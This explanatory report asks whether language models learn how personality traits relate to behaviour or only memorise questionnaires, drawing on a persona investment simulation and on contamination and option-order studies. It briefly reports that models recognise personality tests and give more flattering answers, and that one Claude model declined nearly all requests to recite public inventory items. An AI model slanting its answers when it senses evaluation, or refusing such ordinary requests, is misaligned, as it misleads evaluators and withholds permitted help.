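# Do language models learn how personality traits relate to behaviour, or only how to answer personality questionnaires?

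## What is the question, and what are the possible answers?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text continues. It has learned from an enormous range of human writing, so it can write in many voices, and a user can tell it to act as a particular kind of person, such as a cautious accountant or somebody anxious and quarrelsome. The character described is called a persona. When researchers describe a persona by its personality traits and then give the model a task, its choices often shift in the direction psychologists would expect of a person with those traits, even when the task looks nothing like a personality questionnaire. *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?* (Borman, Pizzato and colleagues, 2024) reported shifts of this kind in a simulated investment task.

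Why this happens is an open question. The model may have learned in training how traits relate to behaviour. Or it may have learned little more than the right answers to personality questionnaires, in which case something else must explain the shift, perhaps the text of the prompt or the way the researchers set up the task. The answer matters to anyone who uses personas as stand-ins for human respondents or hopes to predict a model's behaviour from a questionnaire.

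### Training, prompts and personas

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction slightly. Nobody labels the text with lessons about people, but how a story or a forum quarrel continues is hard to predict without some understanding of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which David's former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he wants himself. A plausible next sentence depends on what David wants and what he is like.

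*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona statistically, as the set of characteristics (traits, values, style) that persist across everything one speaker writes. The same person may be formal at work and casual with friends, so persona and situation together predict behaviour. Inferring the persona therefore helps a model predict the rest of that speaker's text, which is what pretraining trains it to do.

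A base model, which has only been through pretraining, will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods, which include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small, chosen set of examples, in this case well-conducted conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training strengthens the kind that people prefer. Post-training gives the model a helpful and honest default character, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant, but the model can still play other characters.

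In ordinary use the model's weights no longer change, so anything specific to a conversation reaches it through its context window, the text it can take into account at once. This includes the instructions, the user's question and anything the model has already written in the conversation. Assigning a persona means putting a description of it in this window. The description can have very little detail. Borman and colleagues listed five traits, marked each one low, medium or high, and told the model to take on that personality, without giving an age, job or life history. The model's behaviour as that persona depends on both the weights and the text in the window, and much of the disagreement is about how much comes from each.

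### The Big Five and the inventories that measure it

The five traits in that prompt are the Big Five, the standard description of personality in psychology. It came out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which self-descriptions tend to go together across many people. As Jiang, Peng and Yan (2023), in *Personality Differences and Investment Decision-Making*, recount, the same five clusters kept turning up across different questionnaires, languages and cultures:

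- Openness: curiosity, and a readiness for new experiences and unconventional ideas.
- Conscientiousness: being organised, responsible and hardworking.
- Extraversion: sociability, and an interest in the outer world of people and things.
- Agreeableness: a tendency to cooperate and to act unselfishly.
- Neuroticism: emotional instability and proneness to distress.

Each trait is a scale on which everybody has some position, so "a neurotic person" is shorthand for someone who scores high.

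Psychologists measure these positions with inventories, which are questionnaires with fixed items, answer options and scoring rules. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) describes a widely used one, the BFI-2. Its sixty items are short phrases that complete the sentence "I am someone who ...", and the respondent rates each from 1 ("Disagree strongly") to 5 ("Agree strongly"). Item 34, "Worries a lot", is one of twelve that measure neuroticism, which Soto and John rename Negative Emotionality because "neurotic" sounds clinical in everyday speech.

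Agreeing with six of the twelve items, such as item 4 ("Is relaxed, handles stress well"), signals low neuroticism. The scorer reverses answers to these items by subtracting them from 6, so that a 5 counts as a 1. This guards against people who agree with nearly anything. Someone who answers 5 to all twelve items ends up with six 5s and six 1s, which average 3, the middle of the scale. A language model that had learned only to agree whenever the prompt mentions high neuroticism would also score in the middle. To score high, it must agree with the items about worry and disagree with those about calm, which requires either some understanding of what the items mean or a memory of which ones are reversed.

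### Self-report and behaviour

A self-report is what a model says about itself or its persona when given questionnaire items. Behaviour is what the model chooses or writes in a task that does not ask it to describe itself. The two are easy to tell apart in people, since ticking "worries a lot" is plainly different from selling one's shares at the first bad news. A language model produces text in both cases, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

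Even in people, questionnaire answers and behaviour agree less than common sense suggests. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 ways of measuring how willing people are to take risks, using data from some 460,000 respondents. The correlation between people's reported appetite for risk and what they did in gambling or investment tasks was around 0.1 or lower, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20 in human studies, which means that the trait rarely explains more than 4% of the variation between people in that behaviour. So a model whose neurotic persona always took the timid option would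 be more consistent than real neurotic people are, and would exaggerate their behaviour more than simulate it.

### The competing explanations

The *item-mapping explanation* is that the model learned little more than which answers to particular questionnaire items go with which trait labels. Personality questionnaires and their scoring keys are public, so the model may well have been trained on them.

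According to the *association explanation*, the model learned in training how traits relate to kinds of behaviour, and it can apply this to tasks it has never seen. This is hard to learn because the same trait can lead to different behaviour in different situations. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) take up the psychologist Gordon Allport's point that one tendency can appear as quite different acts that serve the same function. Agreeableness, for example, may appear as emotional reassurance in one situation and as a cooperative compromise in another. A model that had learned only a list of typical acts would fail when the situation changed.

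In a stronger version of the association explanation, the *shared-disposition explanation*, taking on a persona puts the network into a single internal state that drives both self-report and behaviour. The plain association explanation does not require such a state, because a model could separately know that neurotic people say they worry and that neurotic people avoid losses, with only the word "neurotic" connecting the two. Kocielnik and colleagues describe a closely related idea, common-cause coupling, in which stable features of the model shape both what it reports and what it does.

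They contrast it with priming by the conversation, where self-report and behaviour match only if the self-report is still in the context window when the model acts. This is one form of the *context explanation*, on which information in the prompt produces the fit between trait and behaviour. On this explanation, the model still needs training to read the prompt, but it doesn't need stored knowledge linking the particular trait to that kind of behaviour.

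The last explanation, the *task-form explanation*, is that the fit comes from the options, the instructions, the wording or the number of measurements. A model has little to work out when a task has two options and one is plainly labelled as risky.

### One persona, two questions

Suppose a prompt describes a persona as high in neuroticism. The model first rates the statement "I worry a lot" as 5. It then chooses whether to invest $1,000 in a bond that pays a certain 5% or in a share fund with an even chance of gaining 40% or losing 30%. Both have an average return of 5%, so a preference for one reflects an attitude to risk.

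Human data suggest that a persona high in neuroticism would choose the bond. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 3,325 members of an American investors' association and found that those high in neuroticism kept less of their money in shares and were more pessimistic about future returns. However, *Religion, personality, or none of them?*, a study of personality and economic preferences, describes earlier work in which the links between the Big Five and risk measures differed in both sign and strength across three samples. The example can still treat the bond as the choice that fits the persona.

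The 5 on the worry item is almost worthless as evidence, because every explanation predicts it. A memorised pairing of label and item would produce it, and so would real knowledge of anxious people. So would the prompt alone, given that "worries a lot" is close to a dictionary definition of neuroticism. Bayes' rule makes the point exact. For the association explanation (A) and the item-mapping explanation (I),

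P(A | answer) / P(I | answer) = [P(answer | A) / P(answer | I)] × [P(A) / P(I)].

If a model would answer 5 about 95% of the time under either explanation, the bracketed ratio of the two likelihoods is 1 and the odds don't change. A correct self-report also doesn't guarantee matching behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable. The models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but there was no detectable change in how readily they gave way to a user's contrary opinion.

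The explanations make different predictions about the investment. A single choice of the bond is still weak evidence, because the model might choose it under any persona. The useful measure is the difference, over many runs, between how often the model chooses the bond with a persona high in neuroticism and how often it does so with an otherwise identical persona low in neuroticism. Rates of 80% and 79% would show that the model is cautious and the trait has no effect, while rates of 80% and 40% would show an effect that needs explaining.

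If the model has learned only item-mapping, the difference should be about zero. The model would have an answer for the worry item but nothing linking that answer to bonds, so it would behave as it does by default.

The association explanation predicts a clear difference in favour of the bond. The difference should persist when no questionnaire comes first, and a similar one should appear when the choice is about accepting a job in an unfamiliar city rather than about money. Its size is harder to predict, because it would be small if the model had learned the actual statistics of human behaviour and large if it had learned the stereotype of the nervous worrier from fiction.

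A shared disposition implies the same difference, but it also implies that anything that strengthens or weakens the internal state should change the worry rating and the investments together. Researchers can test this with a steering vector, which is added to the model's internal activations to push its output in a particular direction. If steering raised the worry rating but didn't change the investments, that would be evidence against a shared disposition, though the model might still know how neurotic people invest.

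If the context explanation is right, the difference should depend on the text in the conversation. The model's own "5" is still there when the investment question arrives, and choosing the bond is the natural continuation. The difference should therefore shrink if the investment question comes in a fresh conversation, and grow again if the persona description mentions a strong fear of losing money. But the bare label "Neuroticism: High" contains nothing about bonds, so if a prompt with only that label still produces the difference, the connection has to come from something other than the text.

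Under the task-form explanation, the difference depends on how the task is presented. It might appear only when the instructions tell the model to keep every action in line with its traits. It might depend on the word "risk" in the description of the fund, or on a format that forces a choice between two extremes when the model would otherwise have split the money. The number of measurements also matters. A single choice is noisy and an average over twenty is much steadier, so a long task can reveal a fit between traits and choices that a one-question survey misses, even if the model uses the same knowledge in both.

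More than one explanation can be true at once. The same model may have memorised the worry item, learned that anxious people dislike losses, and been influenced slightly by its earlier answer and a leading option. In an invented example, the difference is 40 percentage points at first, 30 once the questionnaire is gone from the conversation, and 18 after the researchers also shuffle the options and reword them neutrally. The remaining 18 points are the best candidate for learned association. The drops of 10 and 12 points aren't exact shares for context and task form, because making the changes in another order could give different numbers. Still, the useful question is how much each explanation contributes in a given model and task.

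### Two senses of "learned in training"

A model that picks the bond when given a neurotic persona shows some knowledge about people in general, but this doesn't show that the model itself is anxious or averse to risk. To show that, it would have to behave that way without an assigned persona, for example by being consistently cautious across many tasks.

It is also unclear which tendencies count as the model's own. Marks and colleagues distinguish the network from the Assistant, which they regard as one more character that the network has learned to produce, refined by post-training. If they are right (they say they are unsure how complete this picture is), the model's own tendencies are largely the Assistant's traits, built from the same material as its knowledge of other people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some evidence that this knowledge and the Assistant's traits overlap. When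 models were fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant could pick up the characters' traits, sometimes even arbitrary quirks such as bringing up crows after an unrelated trigger. But an experiment that assigns a persona mainly tests the model's knowledge of characters, so finding out whether the Assistant itself has a tendency requires an experiment without a persona.

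## What did the investment experiment behind the question find?

Borman and four colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia tested whether a persona with particular Big Five traits would invest as a human with those traits would. They were concerned that if a company tries out ideas on simulated customers, and the simulation portrays only some personalities well, the company's decisions will suit those people and may discriminate against everyone else. Their answer was a qualified yes, which they presented as a poster at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

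The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the numbers are out of date. But the researchers also drew a conclusion about what language models learn in training, and their reasoning would apply equally to newer models.

### 243 personas and nine questions

The team set each of five traits to low, medium or high and made one persona for each of the 243 (3⁵) possible profiles. Each level of every trait therefore has 81 personas, and the assigned traits are uncorrelated. This avoids a problem with human samples, where traits usually correlate and a researcher who finds that neurotic people avoid shares has to ask whether another trait is responsible.

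As a check, GPT-4 filled in a Big Five inventory as each persona. Its average scores were a little below those of a human comparison group, but its individual scores were much more spread out. For neuroticism, the standard deviation was 1.34 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.84 in people. If each assigned level produced a single score and the three scores were evenly spaced, that spread would put the least neurotic personas at about 1.4 and the most neurotic at about 4.7, close to the ends of the scale. The scores for openness and neuroticism also had a correlation of −0.43, although the assigned levels were uncorrelated, so at least one label must have influenced answers about a different trait.

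The personas then answered a survey of nine questions, all in one prompt. One question asked whether the persona would research a topic alone or ask for help. Two concerned impulsiveness ("I generally make snap decisions" and a statement about relying on instinct). Three asked how predictable the trend of investments is, how much risk the persona perceives in them and how much profit it expects. The measure of risk appetite used only the answers about risk and profit. The last three questions asked whether the persona would seriously consider solar panels, solar water heating or a wind turbine.

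Most of these questions came from earlier research on people, which gave the team human results for comparison. The three about green energy go back to a large British household survey that Busic-Sontic, Czap and Fuerst analysed in *The role of personality traits in green decision-making* (2017).

### Five companies, all of them bad investments

For the simulated task, the team wrote new material so that it could not have been in the model's training data. Each persona had $1,000 to invest in one of five companies. Before deciding, it could research each company up to five times (25 steps in all), each time either independently or by talking to an expert. The team told the model that both methods would give the same information, but left out any findings because their wording might have influenced the choice. After each step, the model received the same prompt with an updated count of how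 often it had researched each company, and it either named another company and method or invested.

The prompt gave each company's return and the chance of losing the investment. If failure loses the whole stake, the expected value of $1,000 is

1,000 × (1 + return) × (1 − chance of loss).

For Diamond, this is 1,000 × 1.05 × 0.9 = $945.

| Company | Return | Chance of loss | Description in the prompt | Expected value |
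|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 5% | 10% | none | $945 |
| Platinum | 35% | 30% | none | $945 |
| Emerald | 89% | 50% | none | $945 |
| Ruby | 25% | 30% | eco-conscious | $875 |
| Sapphire | 80% | 60% | cutting-edge technology | $720 |

The team made the first three values equal so that a model could not choose simply by picking the best average. The spread of outcomes differs. Diamond nearly always returns $1,050, while Emerald returns $1,890 or nothing with equal probability. All five companies lose money on average, so a persona that cared only about the average would keep its $1,000, but the task did not offer that choice.

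Ruby and Sapphire are poor investments even by this standard, because Ruby has a lower return than Platinum at the same risk, and Sapphire has a lower return than Emerald at a higher risk. The team included them to test whether a persona would give up money for something else it valued, such as the environment or new technology. This complicates the measure of risk appetite, which counts a final investment in either Emerald or Sapphire as risky. A persona high in openness might choose Sapphire because it likes new technology, and the measure would count it as a risk-taker.

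Later work gives some independent support for the link between openness and risk. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), researchers used prompts to set GPT-4o's traits at several intensities, then analysed its risky choices with cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Changing openness produced patterns like those in humans. The paper's summary doesn't report this for any other trait, so the paper supports only part of what the investment task appeared to show.

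### How often the personas matched human research

For each behaviour, the team fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much the behaviour changes as each trait rises:

behaviour = b₀ + b₁O + b₂C + b₃E + b₄A + b₅N + error,

where the letters stand for the five traits. They then compared the sign of each coefficient with the sign that human studies had led them to expect. A plus in the table below means that people higher in the trait should show more of the behaviour. A result that was not statistically significant counts as a miss.

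| Behaviour | O | C | E | A | N | Matches in survey | Matches in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | − | + | − | − | − | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Impulsive decisions | − | − | + | + | − | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Appetite for risk | + | − | + | − | − | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Interest in green products | + | | − | + | | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | | | | | | 10 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The simulation measured learning style by whether a persona chose independent research or the expert, impulsiveness by how little research it did before investing, and interest in green products by how many times it researched Ruby.

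Only two relations had the wrong sign in the simulation. Extraversion had the wrong relation to interest in Ruby, as it did to the green questions in the survey. Personas high in neuroticism should have deliberated longest, but most of them used fewer than five of the 25 research steps.

The team also recorded which personas actually bought Ruby. The totals leave this out because the survey has no equivalent measure. Two of the four expected signs matched. The paper lists agreeableness as both a success and a failure, and one of the two should presumably read "extraversion", but the count is the same either way. Including these four signs would bring the simulation's total to 18 of 22.

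To judge the totals, imagine a model in which the trait labels push behaviour in arbitrary directions. It would match each expected sign with probability ½, like a coin landing heads, and would get nine of the 18 right on average. Such a model would get at least 10 right about 41% of the time, so the survey score is no better than coin flips. The probability of at least 16 is

(153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.0007,

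or about once in 1,500 attempts.

That calculation exaggerates the evidence because it treats the 18 comparisons as independent coin tosses. Several measures come from the same run of the task. A persona that keeps researching scores low on impulsiveness and also has more chances to look at Ruby, because its run lasts longer. If open personas research a lot, this one habit can produce two matches. The model may also use one stereotype for several behaviours. If it portrays an extravert as outgoing and bold, that persona will talk to the expert, decide quickly and choose Emerald, so one stereotype produces three matches. In the extreme case, each trait would provide only one independent piece of evidence, and five coins all land heads once in 32 attempts. The simulation's score still looks better than chance, but the number of matches alone isn't enough to calculate by how much.

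### How reliable is the answer key?

Some of the expected signs have weak support in human studies, which makes a match with them less informative. For learning style, Borman and colleagues relied partly on *The relationship between Personality Traits, Learning Styles and Academic Performance of E-Learners* (Siddiquei and Khalid, 2018), which studied a convenience sample of 144 online students in Pakistan. In that sample, extraversion correlated positively with all four dimensions of learning style, and neuroticism correlated negatively with all four. One dimension runs from active to reflective learning, so extraverted and neurotic students leaned in opposite directions on it. Borman and colleagues expected both groups to prefer learning from others. They took the sign for extraversion from this study and the sign for neuroticism from another, which used a different theory of learning styles.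 The simulation matched both signs, but the Pakistani data alone would support only one.

The expected signs for agreeableness and conscientiousness on risk draw on *Personality and domain specific risk taking* (Nicholson, Soane and colleagues, 2005). That study had a far better sample, with 2,041 participants, but it measured how often people said they took risks in areas such as health, career and finance. A simulation of behaviour that matches these signs therefore matches what people report about themselves, which Bagaïni and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what people do in investment tasks.

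The signs for green products are the most doubtful. Busic-Sontic and colleagues analysed 6,044 British households that owned their homes and split each trait's effect on considering solar or wind power into several routes. One route is through environmental concern, since agreeable people tend to be more concerned and concerned people are more likely to consider solar panels. Through this route alone, agreeableness had a small positive effect (0.0120 in log odds) and extraversion a small negative one (−0.0122). These are the signs in the answer key. Across all routes, the total effect of agreeableness was −0.0729 and statistically significant, so agreeable homeowners were on the whole less likely to have considered an installation. The total effect of extraversion was +0.0054, indistinguishable from zero.

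Other research doesn't settle whether extraversion is positively or negatively linked to green behaviour. *Personality Trait Effects on Green Household Installations* (Busic-Sontic and Brick, 2018) again found a weak negative link through environmental concern, this time among 3,468 German households. But *Big Five and HEXACO Personality Traits, Proenvironmental Attitudes, and Behaviors* (Soutter, Bates and Mõttus, 2020), which combined 38 sources with 44,993 participants, found that extraversion had slight positive correlations with green attitudes (0.09) and green behaviour (0.10). GPT-4's extraverted personas may therefore have been closer to real extraverts than the answer key was when they showed interest in Ruby.

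The expected sign for openness and impulsiveness has a different problem. Borman and colleagues note that human research links openness to sensation-seeking, which would suggest a positive sign. They chose a negative one because their simulation measured impulsiveness by how little a persona sought new knowledge, and open people like to seek it. That makes sense for the simulation, but the survey asked about snap decisions and instinct, not seeking knowledge. GPT-4 therefore "failed" on the survey against a sign chosen to fit the simulation.

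Reversing the signs in question changes individual matches, but the simulation still has more matches than the survey. The sign for openness and impulsiveness is reversed only in the survey, while the signs for agreeableness and extraversion on green products and for neuroticism on learning style are reversed in both formats. If the reported misses were effects in the opposite direction, the totals become 10 for the survey and 15 for the simulation.

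### From the scores to a claim about training

Borman and colleagues used this gap to argue against what the previous section called the item-mapping explanation. Their argument has four steps:

1. If the model had learned only which answers to particular questions go with which traits, it would do better on the survey than on a new task.
2. It did worse on the survey.
3. So it must have learned more than the answers to particular questions.
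4. So in training it learned to associate traits with behaviour itself, which allowed it to act appropriately in a new task.

The starting assumption is the weakest part. A model could have memorised the standard personality inventories and their scoring rules, but that would not help it answer a question about wind turbines. It could also have memorised findings from the studies that supplied the questions, but it would have had to learn the direction of each effect from a few papers, sometimes from a table of regression coefficients. The team chose questions without an obvious link to any trait, partly to reduce the chance that the model would reproduce correlations from its training data. If they succeeded, a model that had only memorised answers would score at about chance on the survey, as GPT-4 did.

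So the simulation is evidence against item-mapping, but the poor survey score is not. The simulation counts as evidence even without a comparison with the survey, because item-mapping predicts that traits have no effect on the investments.

The association explanation doesn't easily account for the survey score. A model that knows conscientious people are careful with money should be able to show this in a questionnaire as well as in a task. But GPT-4's conscientious personas had the expected attitude to risk only in the simulation. Six signs were wrong in the survey and right in the simulation, and the reverse never occurred. If the model had learned the associations, we still need to explain why it didn't use them in the survey.

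Poor measurement may be the reason. The survey asked how much risk the persona perceives, without naming an investment. A cautious person and a gambler can agree that a venture is dangerous and still make opposite decisions. The survey measured learning style with a single yes-or-no question, while the simulation could record up to 25 choices of research method.

The team's results for GPT-3.5 also complicate the comparison between survey and simulation. In an appendix table headed as that model's survey results, 14 of the 18 coefficients have the expected sign. (This count is more lenient than the one for GPT-4, because the table does not mark which coefficients are statistically significant.) If the heading is correct, the older model did well on the same survey that GPT-4 did so poorly on, and the gap between survey and simulation may have been peculiar to GPT-4. But the table also has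 a row for investment in green products, which, according to the paper, the survey could not measure, so it may contain simulation results under the wrong heading.

The last step, from "more than answers to particular questions" to "associations learned in training", skips other possible explanations, as the team knew. In their discussion, they suggest that the simulation may have worked better because of "the larger amount of information present in the context window", or because of the task itself, and they call for further research. These correspond to the context and task-form explanations. In the conclusion, they omit both and return to what models learn during training, though they still say only that the results "suggest" this.

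The example prompt for the simulation contains no questionnaire answers, so the personas were not simply staying consistent with something they had already said about themselves. It also doesn't explain how any trait relates to investing, so the model had to supply the connection itself. But the model could have done this without knowing how neurotic investors really behave. It would be enough to know that neurotic means anxious and that anxious people avoid danger, especially since the prompt told the model to make sure that every action fitted the persona's traits.

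GPT-4's neurotic personas hurried, which may suggest that the model had learned a stereotype rather than how neurotic people behave. The human study behind the opposite expectation linked neuroticism to longer planning, whereas people often imagine that a nervous person is as likely to act in a panic. One result can't establish a pattern, but a model's behaviour reveals more about what it has learned when the stereotype and the human data disagree than when they agree.

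### Right direction, unknown size

Even a perfect score of 18 would not show that the personas behaved like people, because the score doesn't measure how strongly each trait affected behaviour. In the table for GPT-3.5, the coefficient is 0.0020 for openness and risk appetite and −0.4066 for extraversion and learning alone. Both have the expected sign, although the first is practically zero.

An effect that is far too strong would also count as a match. If 45% of the 81 personas with high neuroticism and 55% of the 81 with low neuroticism chose a risky company, the correlation between neuroticism and risky choice would be −0.10, which is typical of human research on personality. If the figures were 5% and 95%, the correlation would be −0.90, and neuroticism would almost completely determine the choice. Both results would count equally as matches with human studies, but a bank that used the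 second to predict how its anxious customers would invest would be badly wrong.

More recent work suggests that models may exaggerate how strongly traits relate to behaviour. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) describes experiments in which model-driven agents with graded personas searched for food under threat from a predator. The researchers estimated risk tolerance from the agents' choices. With personas made of Big Five statements, the rank correlation between persona level and estimated risk tolerance was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. Human studies rarely find correlations above about 0.20, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the experimenters chose evenly graded personas and people's traits aren't evenly spread. The Big Five personas also unintentionally changed two parameters that describe how the agents learn.

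## How much do models remember of the questionnaires themselves?

Borman and colleagues invented the companies in their task, so no model could have memorised which one a neurotic person should choose. Most research on the personality of language models uses published inventories, and there is a strong case for the item-mapping explanation of those results. The BFI-44, the shorter predecessor of the BFI-2, has 44 items, so a model would only need to memorise which trait each item measures and which items are reverse-scored. It could then produce a perfect neurotic profile on request without knowing what neurotic people do. This would also explain the mismatch between self-report and behaviour in *The Personality Illusion*.

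Researchers call the presence of test items or scoring rules in a model's training data contamination. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, made the first systematic attempt to measure it for psychological questionnaires. (This is a different team from the one behind *The Personality Illusion*.)

### Five tests of memory

The team tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the English versions of four inventories. These were the BFI-44, the PVQ-40 (which measures values), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and the SD-3 (which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy).

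In the first test, the model received only the name of the inventory and an item's number, and had to write out the item. The team compared its answer with the real wording using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means, so a paraphrase could earn credit. Two texts with the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. The models averaged 0.31. As a baseline, the team compared the items with short definitions of the traits they measure, which gave 0.32. So the average model did no better than someone who knew only which trait an item measured and wrote down a definition of it.

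This test can underestimate memory, because a model may have memorized all 44 items but not their numbers. Some scores also depend on very few answers, because the team excluded refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 98.5% of the requests for BFI-44 items.

For the second test, a psychologist picked the most informative word in each item and the team hid it. For example, "I see myself as someone who is reserved" gives almost no clue to the missing word when "reserved" is hidden. The models recovered the exact word 39% of the time. Nobody knows how an uncontaminated model would do, so the team used the 10th percentile of the 21 models' scores as a rough baseline. This baseline ranged from 16% for the BFI-44 to 41% for the PVQ-40, perhaps partly because some sentences make the missing word easy to guess.

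The third test gave the model an item and a list of the traits in the inventory, and the model had to match them. The score for each trait is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of items assigned to the trait that really belong to it, and recall is the share of the trait's items that the model found. Averaged over the traits, random guessing among five gives about 0.2. The models averaged 0.94.

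In the fourth test, the models had to state how many points each answer option earns, including on reversed items. Error is the average distance from the official score, so lower is better. On a scale with K options, random guessing has an expected error of (K² − 1)/(3K), or 1.60 for five options. The models averaged 0.44 across the four inventories. The largest Llama model had an error of 2.25 on the BFI-44, much worse than guessing. A model that wrote every scale backwards would have an error of (4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4)/5 = 2.4, so Llama may have reproduced the scoring correctly except for listing the points in reverse order.

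In the last test, the model received an item and a target score (the lowest, middle or highest possible) and had to choose the answer that earns that score. The average error was 0.45, compared with 1.73 for random choices on a five-point scale.

| Test | Baseline | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out the item (similarity) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Recovering the hidden word (success rate) | 0.16 to 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
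| Matching item to trait (F1) | 0.20 with five traits | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Scoring the options (error) | 1.60 with five options | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Hitting a target score (error) | 1.73 with five options | 0.45 | 0.10 |

GPT-5 did best on the BFI-44. It recovered 84% of the hidden words and made no errors in scoring or in hitting targets. When another model graded the written-out items from 1 to 6 for similarity to the originals, GPT-5 averaged 5.74 on the BFI-44, while most other models were below 2. GPT-5 has almost certainly memorised much of that inventory. Larger models tended to show more contamination than smaller ones from the same family, so today's best models may well remember at least as much.

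### Matching items without remembering them

Most of the other models matched items to traits well despite remembering little of the wording. GPT-4o mini recovered only 17% of the hidden words in the BFI-44 but matched its items with an F1 of 0.96. When the models tried to write out items, their average similarity to the originals was 0.36 for the BFI-44 but only 0.17 for the MFQ, well below the 0.30 that a definition would have scored. Yet they matched items about equally well on the two inventories, with F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.96. If matching depended on memorised wording, they should have been much worse at it on the MFQ.

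The likely reason is that the items are easy to understand. Anyone who knows what the five traits mean can see that "worries a lot" belongs under neuroticism. The scoring test is not much harder, because the prompt named the trait and included a reminder to reverse the scale where necessary. Han and colleagues call success on these two tests "evaluation memorization", but a model that had never seen a personality questionnaire might also pass them by understanding the words.

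Still, poor recall doesn't prove that nothing was memorised. A model may have stored a link between item and trait that only works when it sees the item, just as students often recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice exam when they couldn't have written it down. Matching items to traits also looks harder in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024), which gave GPT-4 the 120 items of another public questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO. Without worked examples, GPT-4 named the right trait for only 55% of them, although it could always tell whether an item indicated a high or low level of the trait. The IPIP-NEO may simply have more ambiguous items, but understanding the words was evidently not enough for a near-perfect score on it.

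Of the five abilities, hitting a target score matters most for this report's question, because a prompt such as "Neuroticism: High" requires almost the same thing. A model that can do this will give the right self-report for nearly any persona, whether it relies on memory or on the meaning of the words. Han and colleagues describe the ability as strategic, but they gave the models the score to aim for, so the test doesn't show that models adjust their answers without being asked.

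PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* describes a *PNAS Nexus* study in which models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, seemed to recognise personality tests and then gave more flattering answers. The effect was stronger in newer and larger models. This matters mostly when a model answers without an assigned persona. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 2.11 for neuroticism and 4.69 for conscientiousness on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 and 3.55 in people. These scores could be flattering, or they could fairly describe an assistant that developers have trained to be calm and diligent.

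### When the order of the options decides the answer

Questionnaire answers can also depend on details unrelated to personality. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave about 1,000 questionnaire items to models with 1.5 to 30 billion weights, which are small and primitive by current standards. They listed the answer options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate", then repeated the test with the order reversed.

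The average neuroticism score of one model, GPT-NeoX-20B, fell from 3.60 to 2.38. The human average was 2.80, so the model seemed more neurotic than people in one version and less neurotic in the other. In fact it had hardly responded to the items at all, and had chosen "Very Accurate" for 98.9% of them. If a model always gives that answer, it earns 5 points on each normal item and 1 on each reversed item. With a share p of normal items, its average is

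5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p,

which is 3.60 when p is 0.65. If reversing the options makes it always choose "Very Inaccurate", the average becomes 6 − 3.60 = 2.40, almost exactly the observed figure. The score reflected how many neuroticism items were reversed and revealed nothing about the model's personality.

These results are an extreme case of the task-form explanation. They don't support item-mapping, because a model that had memorised the right answers would give them in either order. They are sometimes cited alongside contamination as reasons to distrust inventories, but the two are different problems.

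The problem persisted in somewhat later models. Lee and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3, and found that reversing the order of the options changed 62.0% of answers on the BFI. GPT-5 clearly takes the items into account, since it could not otherwise have scored every option on the BFI-44 correctly. Its average trait scores also hardly change with the amount of reasoning it does before answering. Neither result rules out a smaller effect of option order, so a careful experiment should still shuffle the options.

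### The same questionnaire in another language

PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, describes a more recent and more puzzling finding about language, from a study in *Royal Society Open Science*. Researchers in China gave the BFI-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese, and also in French to Le Chat, which comes from the French company Mistral. They ran each test 30 times, collecting 330 completed questionnaires, and found that the language alone could significantly change the traits that appeared in the answers. These models were no longer the newest when the study came out, but they are much more capable than the ones Song and colleagues tested.

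The size of the effect varies between models. *Beyond BFI* (2025) replaced questionnaire items with a word-association test in which models link everyday words to comedy or tragedy. GPT-4o had nearly the same pessimism score in English and Chinese, while LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 0.30 in English and 0.47 in Chinese. The test avoids memorised inventory items, but it is less clear what it measures. GPT-4o linked "was", "them" and "time" to tragedy, which may reflect how people write about sad events more than it reflects pessimism.

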